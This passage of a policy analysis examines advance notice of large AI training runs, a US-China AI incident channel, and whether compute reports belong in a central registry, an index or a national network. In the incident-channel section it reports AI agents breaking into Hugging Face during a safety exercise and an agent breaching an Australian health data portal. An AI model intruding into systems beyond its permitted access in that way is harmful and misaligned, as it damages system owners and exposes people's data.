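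Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. That would favor a brief notification about a training run over a joint monitoring center. But the brief missile notifications had a great advantage because each side already owned the satellites and radars to check them.

### Notice or permission?

Proposals for AI differ in whether a developer must only announce a run or must wait for approval. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval, and it would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that many completed runs have exceeded. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Korsvik's run would be 120 times the limit, so it would be illegal under the draft even with advance notice.

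Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, so they could catch an unannounced run in progress. The draft therefore does not depend on developers announcing large runs honestly. A system based on notices alone would be much easier to negotiate, but developers could also evade it much more easily.

The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to give notice before training starts, because its two-week deadline can run from the day a developer learns that its model will pass the threshold. A company that reserves chips for a run that large knows this in advance. But if it decides the size of the run at the last moment, the notice can arrive two weeks into training. The Act also gives the Commission no general power to approve a run in advance.

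Notice can also serve as a *confidence-building measure*, a step that reassures a rival without limiting what either side may do. This idea is less developed for training runs than for missiles. A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley proposed six such measures for AI, including hotlines and shared incident reports, but not advance notice of training. Belfield proposes that safety institutes exchange companies' expected start dates, but he does not say how far ahead, or what should happen if a company changes its plans.

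### A notice for Korsvik's run

A notice for a large training run could be about as short as a provider's report. Suppose that Korsvik plans to start on 1 March 2027 and files this notice 30 days earlier:

| Field | Korsvik's entry | What a provider could confirm before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and ultimate parent | Holding company in Luxembourg, with its Legal Entity Identifier | Its own customer's identity; behind a reseller, only if the reseller names the end user |
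| Places of training | Norway, Japan and Canada | Only its own share |
| Chips | 15,300 H100s in each country | Yes, for its own site, from the reservation |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May 2027 | Dates of the rental, but not of the training |
| Planned compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at most 1.5 × 10^26 | The most that its reserved chips could perform |
| Kind of job | Initial training of a new general-purpose model | No, though chip readings could later show whether the job is training |
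| Safety tests | Tests at two points during the run and before release | No |
| Protection against theft | Encrypted copies, access for named staff only | Only the data center's own security |
| Contact | An engineer whom the authority can reach at any hour | No, but the authority can call |

Cloud providers could confirm most of the quantities but little about how Korsvik intends to use the chips. An authority that cares mainly about safety tests would have to rely on Korsvik's word until inspectors or evaluators could check it.

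The providers could also file their own notices when a customer reserves the chips. The 2024 American draft came close to this, because a signed contract could start its 15-day deadline. If all three of Korsvik's providers reported their contracts before March, the authorities could add up the planned compute and find the split run before it began, even if Korsvik hadn't told the truth about it.

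Using reservations as notice works less well for a customer on a long lease. A developer that rents 50,000 chips for three years can start one run after another without placing a new order, and a developer with its own data center needs no order at all. In both cases, only the developer can give notice of a particular run. Reports based on reservations would also cover many customers who never train a large model, so they should supplement the developer's notice rather than replace it.

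### Nobody sees a training run take off

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, so the United States would know almost at once if Russia launched one without giving notice. Satellites can also photograph a data center and detect some of its waste heat, but chips produce heat both when they train a model and when they serve a finished one to the public. A foreign government could not tell from satellite evidence alone that Korsvik had started training.

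Provider reports could partly replace the satellites. In the example, the three reports would arrive by day 38, when each provider had supplied about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reports also gave the number of reserved chips and the end date of the rental, analysts who had linked the three reports could project a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With no notice on file, Korsvik would already have broken the rule, and the authorities could act without first proving what the model was for. This is an advantage of requiring both a notice and a report.

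Without provider reports, a notice rule would mostly gather information about developers who obey it. It would also miss a government that secretly trains a model on its own chips. Under the missile agreements, by contrast, a government has little to gain from hiding a launch, because the other side will probably see it anyway.

### What a false alarm would look like

An officer who sees an unexpected missile launch may have only minutes to decide whether it is an attack. A notice sent the day before can keep the officer from mistaking a harmless launch for one.

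Advance notice of a training run is useful mainly because it gives authorities time to ask questions and arrange a visit, so it is of little use if they have no power to do either. Notice could also reassure a government that might otherwise mistake a sudden rise in another country's chip use for a secret military project. This benefit is smaller because no government has to respond to a training run within minutes, and it would have weeks to ask for an explanation first.

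Notice might even make a race worse. If an American developer announced a run ten times larger than any before it, Chinese developers might bring forward their own plans, and American developers could just as easily react that way to a Chinese announcement. Notice of a missile launch differs in this respect, because it does not give the other country a reason to launch a missile of its own. It is hard to predict how often notice of a training run would speed up competitors' plans, since companies already publicize their large data centers and competitors watch them closely.

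### Plans that change midway

Unlike a missile test, which is over in less than an hour, a training run lasts for months, and its size can change along the way. Chips fail, engineers go back to an earlier copy of the model, and a run that is going well may continue longer than planned. If Korsvik trained for another 30 days at the same rate, its total would rise from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the maximum in its notice.

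The rules should therefore allow a range, and require an update when the developer expects to go above it. The missile notices are valid for four days, which suggests also allowing a window for the start date, perhaps 30 days. If the range or window were too wide, the notice would be useless, because a developer could announce "up to 10^27 FLOP during 2027" and not have to file again that year.

Developers should have to report canceled training runs. Nobody has to report a canceled missile launch, because the other side can see that no missile flew. But if a compute authority heard nothing more about Korsvik's run, it would not know whether the company had dropped the plan or moved it to a country outside the pool. If Korsvik reported a cancellation, the providers could confirm that it had given up its reserved chips.

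### How much the notice gives away

Alberque and colleagues suggest that China has avoided a launch notification agreement with the United States partly because notice would help American intelligence agencies watch its tests. China has still given notice at least once, in September 2024, when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. It told the United States in advance, and reportedly also Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand, probably to limit alarm in the region.

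An AI developer has a similar reason for caution, because a notice would reveal much the same information as a provider's report, but sooner. If competitors saw the notice 30 days before training started, they would have four months before it ended to adjust prices, recruit Korsvik's engineers or speed up work on their own model. Notices therefore need at least as much protection as the most sensitive provider reports.

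The 1988 agreement offers a partial solution, because it lets a country name a quarter of an ocean instead of the submarine's position. Similarly, Norway could receive Korsvik's full notice and tell foreign governments only that a company expected to begin a run of between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the spring. This would reassure them that Norway knew about the run, but it would not help them find the parts in Japan and Canada. The authorities would still need to match identifiers to find those.

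Korsvik could also send the foreign authorities only a hash of the notice, as suggested earlier for provider reports. They could check afterwards that the notice existed before the run and that nobody had changed it. But they could not ask questions about it in the meantime, so this method would protect secrets but lose most of the benefit of early notice.

For the fuller version, 30 days seems a reasonable notice period to try first. It leaves time for a few questions and an inspection, and a company that needs 46,000 chips will usually have to reserve them more than 30 days ahead. A much longer notice period would lead to more leaks and more notices for runs that never take place.

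### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The danger of a false alarm is much greater when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might reasonably mistake it for an American attack.

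On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The quoted statements do not define an incident or give an opening date for the channel.

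Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting brought few details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the talks would cover the direct channel and ways of testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. Neither government appears to have announced by December that the incident channel was working.

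Nothing published about the US-China channel mentions training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two countries would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

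The channel would still need some of the same groundwork as a system for governments to exchange notices of training runs. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably hire technical staff for the work.

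Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have been unreliable. Their defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but Alberque and colleagues report that many attempts to use it failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over direct contact with the United States. Except in an emergency, a caller must request a conversation 48 hours ahead. In August 2022 China cut off defense contacts altogether, and most senior contact did not resume until after a summit in November 2023.

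The US-Russian centers have kept working through worse relations, perhaps because they carry routine messages that staff on both sides expect and know how to answer. Routine notices of training runs could give a US-Chinese channel similar practice between emergencies. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could therefore begin by exchanging only the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP that each expects on its territory in the next three months, without naming the developers.

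## Should the reports sit in one central registry or stay with national authorities?

Governments that exchange reports or advance notices must decide where to keep them. With a *central registry*, Norway, Japan and Canada would send their complete reports on Korsvik to an international agency, whose analysts would store and compare them.

In a *central index*, each country would send the agency one line per report. In Korsvik's case, each line would give the parent company's Legal Entity Identifier, the total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the number of the national file with the details. The agency would add up the totals and then ask the three authorities for their files.

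In a *network*, each authority would keep its reports and answer searches from the others, either openly or through the encrypted calculations described earlier. The Egmont Group and the tax authorities run different kinds of network, while the OPCW keeps something closer to a registry.

### The comparison that financial regulators made

Financial regulators faced this choice after the G20 ordered companies to report derivatives trades. By 2014, 25 trade repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or planned, and no regulator could see all the reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) set out three ways to combine them in a consultation draft that February, the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014):

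- a central database that regularly copies the reports from every repository
- a central catalogue that records where the reports are and fetches them when a regulator asks a question
- direct collection, in which each regulator gathers raw reports from the repositories and combines them itself

The catalogue resembles a compute index but would not hold any amounts. A compute index would already contain the totals, so it could flag Korsvik before anyone asked about the company.

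The draft proposed nine criteria. Two covered whether regulators would get all the data they needed and whether they could combine it in new ways. Two were legal criteria, covering what a system needed before it could start and how easily regulators could get data from it afterwards. The other five were common formats, data quality, room for growth, adaptability, and resilience to failures or attacks. The draft left out cost because the FSB thought it was too early to estimate.

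In September 2014 the FSB announced that the database and the catalogue were both "highly preferable" to direct collection, the only method then available, but it did not choose between the two (FSB, 2014). The European Banking Federation had also called direct collection undesirable.

Two of the reasons in the draft matter for compute, and one is double counting. Once trades have been added up, nobody can find the duplicates in the total. A compute index therefore needs to list each report separately and mark resold compute.

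A central system also gives repositories less control over their data. A repository that sends in its reports every day does not know who will read them or why, so it has to rely on the system to enforce any limits. Some countries let repositories give data only to national authorities, and both central designs would have required many countries to change their laws. The draft suggested sending the data through national authorities to avoid some of these problems. Most compute proposals would also use national authorities.

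### What regulators built instead

The final study, the FSB's *Feasibility Study on Approaches to Aggregate OTC Derivatives Data* (2014), recommended that work on a global system should not wait for worldwide identifiers. But the FSB put off detailed work on technology and costs until there was progress on identifiers and the law. That progress was slow. A year before its members' deadline for removing legal barriers, the FSB (2017) found "major gaps" in their efforts.

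The Financial Stability Board's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2019) reported that 23 of the board's 24 member jurisdictions had comprehensive rules for reporting derivatives trades by October 2019, but it still described common data formats as a preparatory step. In the meantime, regulators had built regional systems. The European Securities and Markets Authority offered a single point of access to repositories in the EU, and Britain had its own system for combining reports. Hong Kong was still negotiating for access to foreign data.

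Nobody appears to have built a single global trade repository. A reporter for WatersTechnology's *Will there ever be one TR to rule them all?* asked eight industry sources whether there could ever be one, and the consensus was "Not a hope in hell!"

In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed, costing its banks more than $10 billion. It had spread its bets among several banks, each of which knew only its own share, much as Korsvik spreads its training run. The size of the whole portfolio surprised both banks and regulators, according to *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?*. That July an executive at DTCC, which runs repositories, told FOW (2021) that the data regulators collected gave no global view of risk.

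ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, disagrees in part. Its *Hidden in Plain Sight* argues that regulators can already add up a company's trades by its Legal Entity Identifier, and points out that ESMA identified Archegos's positions in repository data. But American rules on reporting this kind of swap did not take effect until November 2021, so the Archegos case supports complete reporting at least as strongly as it supports central storage.

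A much smaller central database did succeed. In March 2013 the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, opened a data hub on the world's most important banks. National authorities in ten jurisdictions collected weekly figures on each bank's 50 largest exposures and forwarded them to the hub, which sent standard reports back. A country had to contribute data to receive any, and the hub needed the supplier's written consent to release anything beyond those reports.

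The hub covered only about 30 banks, so it is a closer precedent for a compute pool than the derivatives market, which has millions of trades. It shows that governments will put confidential data about their largest companies in one place when the group is small and the data set is narrow. But those governments already had experience supervising the banks together, which compute authorities would lack.

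### Counting the connections

A network of 40 countries has 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, whereas a registry or index needs only 40 connections. The network doesn't need a separate cable or agreement for each pair, because countries can share one messaging system and sign one treaty, as the tax authorities do. But each country still has to decide whether it trusts each of the other 39 with its data, which makes 1,560 decisions.

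The searches would be manageable. If the pool received the 130 reports a year assumed earlier, and each authority searched the other 39 countries' records for every customer reported to it, there would be 5,070 searches a year. Software could run them in minutes. If an official needed half an hour to answer each one, they would take more than 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

Missing answers are a bigger problem. If each of the 39 authorities' systems had a 98% chance of answering on a given day, independently of the others, all 39 would answer on only about 45% of days. The software could try again the next day, but it would have to show which countries had not replied. Otherwise Norway might take a missing reply from Japan to mean that Korsvik was not training there.

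### How Interpol stores other countries' records

Interpol, the international police organization, combines central storage with national control. If Portuguese police want officers abroad to look out for a stolen passport, Portugal's national bureau enters the passport number in a database that Interpol manages. Bureaus in all member countries can search the database over the I-24/7 communications system, according to Interpol's *Operational data services and databases for police*. Portugal can still correct or withdraw the record and stop particular countries from seeing it.

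Reforms in 2016 clarified who is responsible for Interpol's data, according to the law firm NGM. National bureaus are responsible for the data they send, and Interpol's General Secretariat is responsible for storing and using it. Each country is responsible for the data it receives and for keeping its own databases up to date.

A compute registry could adopt the same division. Japan would remain responsible for its report on Korsvik and could hide it from a rival government. But Japan should not be able to hide it from the agency's analysts, who would need it to calculate Korsvik's total compute.

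Interpol also has an independent data-protection authority, now called the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, whose origins go back to the 1980s, according to Interpol's *Data protection*. People can ask the commission to show, correct or delete data about them without going through a government. Korsvik would want the same right if Canada had counted its chips twice, but the OPCW's confidentiality commission would not provide it.

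But Interpol's members can change the commission's powers. IELR's *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing of Data* (2026) describes recent amendments to the commission's statute as controversial. One amendment ties the commission's power over such requests to data that Interpol processes for international police cooperation. Governments could make a compute commission's powers harder to change by writing them into the treaty.

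These safeguards have not prevented misuse. In 2018 Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, on an Interpol notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's policy did not allow a country to obtain notices against refugees who had fled it. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but al-Araibi spent more than two months in a Thai jail. Some governments have also reported their critics' passports as stolen so that border officers abroad would stop them. The European Criminal Bar Association wrote in February that serious problems remained, and its *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) proposes reforms.

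A government could similarly misuse a compute registry by filing a false report that pushes a foreign competitor's total above the run threshold. The digital signatures suggested earlier would make this harder.

Central staff can also impose checks on a single unreliable member. In March 2022, Interpol stopped Russia from sending wanted-person messages directly to other countries and began reviewing them first. In a network of national authorities, each of the other members would have to do that checking itself.

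Interpol's size does not show that governments would put compute reports in a central registry. Police enter stolen passports in Interpol's database because they want officers abroad to see those records, whereas Norway would rather not show anyone its report on Korsvik until there is a match.

### What each design finds and what it exposes

A registry would give analysts the best chance of finding a split run whose customers share no identifier. Suppose the Canadian provider names only Maple Ridge, the reseller, and not the Korsvik company behind it. An index would show two linked reports, totaling 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and an apparently unrelated Canadian customer. Analysts with the full reports might notice that all three customers rented the same chips on the same dates and that their clusters exchanged data. That would be only a hint, but it would be enough reason to ask Canada about the customer.

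An index protects confidentiality less than it seems to, because it holds the customer's name and total compute, the two facts a competitor would most like to know. The addresses of the data centers, the exact dates and the personal details of owners and staff stay with national authorities.

Countries could make the index less revealing by reporting ranges. If all three reported Korsvik's use as between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the total could be from 9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the agency would ask for the files. A customer with two entries between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 could have used at most 6 × 10^25, so the agency would not need its files unless it suspected unreported use. Wider ranges would protect more secrets but lead the agency to open the files of more innocent customers.

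A hacker who broke into a central registry could take every report at once, and hackers have already targeted international agencies such as the OPCW and the IAEA. In a network of national authorities, the same hacker would get only one country's reports. But the reports would not be spread evenly. The United States controls about 74% of high-end AI compute, according to the estimate cited earlier. If reports followed the same pattern, a breach of the American authority would expose about 96 of the 130.

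The choice affects what happens to a country's reports if it withdraws. If Japan left a registry, its old reports could stay there, and analysts could still count them toward Korsvik's total. If it left a network, the agency would immediately lose access to them. With an index, the agency would keep the Japanese totals but lose access to the files behind them. Japan might hesitate to join a registry because its reports could stay there after it left. A treaty could settle the matter by letting the agency keep a departing member's reports until their normal deletion date.

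| | Central registry | Central index | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting split runs | Strongest, because analysts can also compare dates, chips and traffic | Good if providers identify the parent company | Similar to an index if everybody answers; weak without exact identifiers |
| Secrecy | Agency sees full reports | Agency sees each customer's identity and total | With encrypted searches, members see only matches |
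| Damage from a breach | Every report | Every customer and total, but few details | One country's reports, which could be most of them |
| Speed | Comparison on arrival, with the details at hand | Comparison on arrival, then a wait for files | As fast as the slowest member, then a wait for files |
| Cost | A secure center with analysts | A smaller center, plus staff to open national files | No central store, but a reliable search system in every country |
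| Legal obstacles | Laws must allow full reports to leave the country | Fewer fields leave, including the most sensitive business figures | No standing collection abroad, but answers still need a legal basis |
| Equal access for small states | Shared analysts can serve every member | Same alerts for all; files depend on their owners | Depends on each state's own staff and on others' willingness |
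| A member's withdrawal | Old reports can remain | Totals can remain, but not the files | Its data disappear from searches at once |

The row on cost is the least certain, since the FSB never published a full estimate even for derivatives. Storing 130 reports would cost almost nothing in any design. Most of the money would go to security and staff. In a network, every country would have to keep a search system running, even if it received only one report a year.

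Equal access depends on the rules as well as the design. If a registry copied the Basel hub and gave data only to contributors, a country without large data centers would receive none.

### Which conditions favor which design

A central registry makes the most sense for a small group of close allies, or under a treaty that already gives an agency inspectors, who would need the details anyway. It is also the best choice while identifiers are unreliable, because people can notice links between reports that software misses. The United States would have the least reason to agree, since on the figures above it would submit 96 reports and gain access to 34.

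An index is a reasonable compromise for a large group whose members trust the agency more than they trust one another. Forty countries would need only 40 connections, and small states would receive the same alerts as large ones. The index works only if providers report the ultimate parent company and the end user behind any reseller, and if the treaty requires countries to hand over the basic facts soon after a match.

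A network of national authorities is the most plausible design if both the United States and China take part, since neither is likely to let an agency store a list of its developers' training runs. It also suits a few countries that want to start soon. Six countries form only 15 pairs, and their authorities could test encrypted searches without founding an institution. They would still need to give the system's operator legal authority to run it, as the dispute over Europol's role in FIU.net showed. They would also have to trust one another to enter complete lists, because no central staff would check them.

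Governments do not have to choose permanently. The FSB found that every option required common identifiers and data formats, so the work of developing them would not be wasted. A network that used them could later add an index, and an index could later collect full reports on the largest runs. Reversing these steps is harder, because a country that withdraws its reports from a registry can't be sure that nobody has kept a copy.
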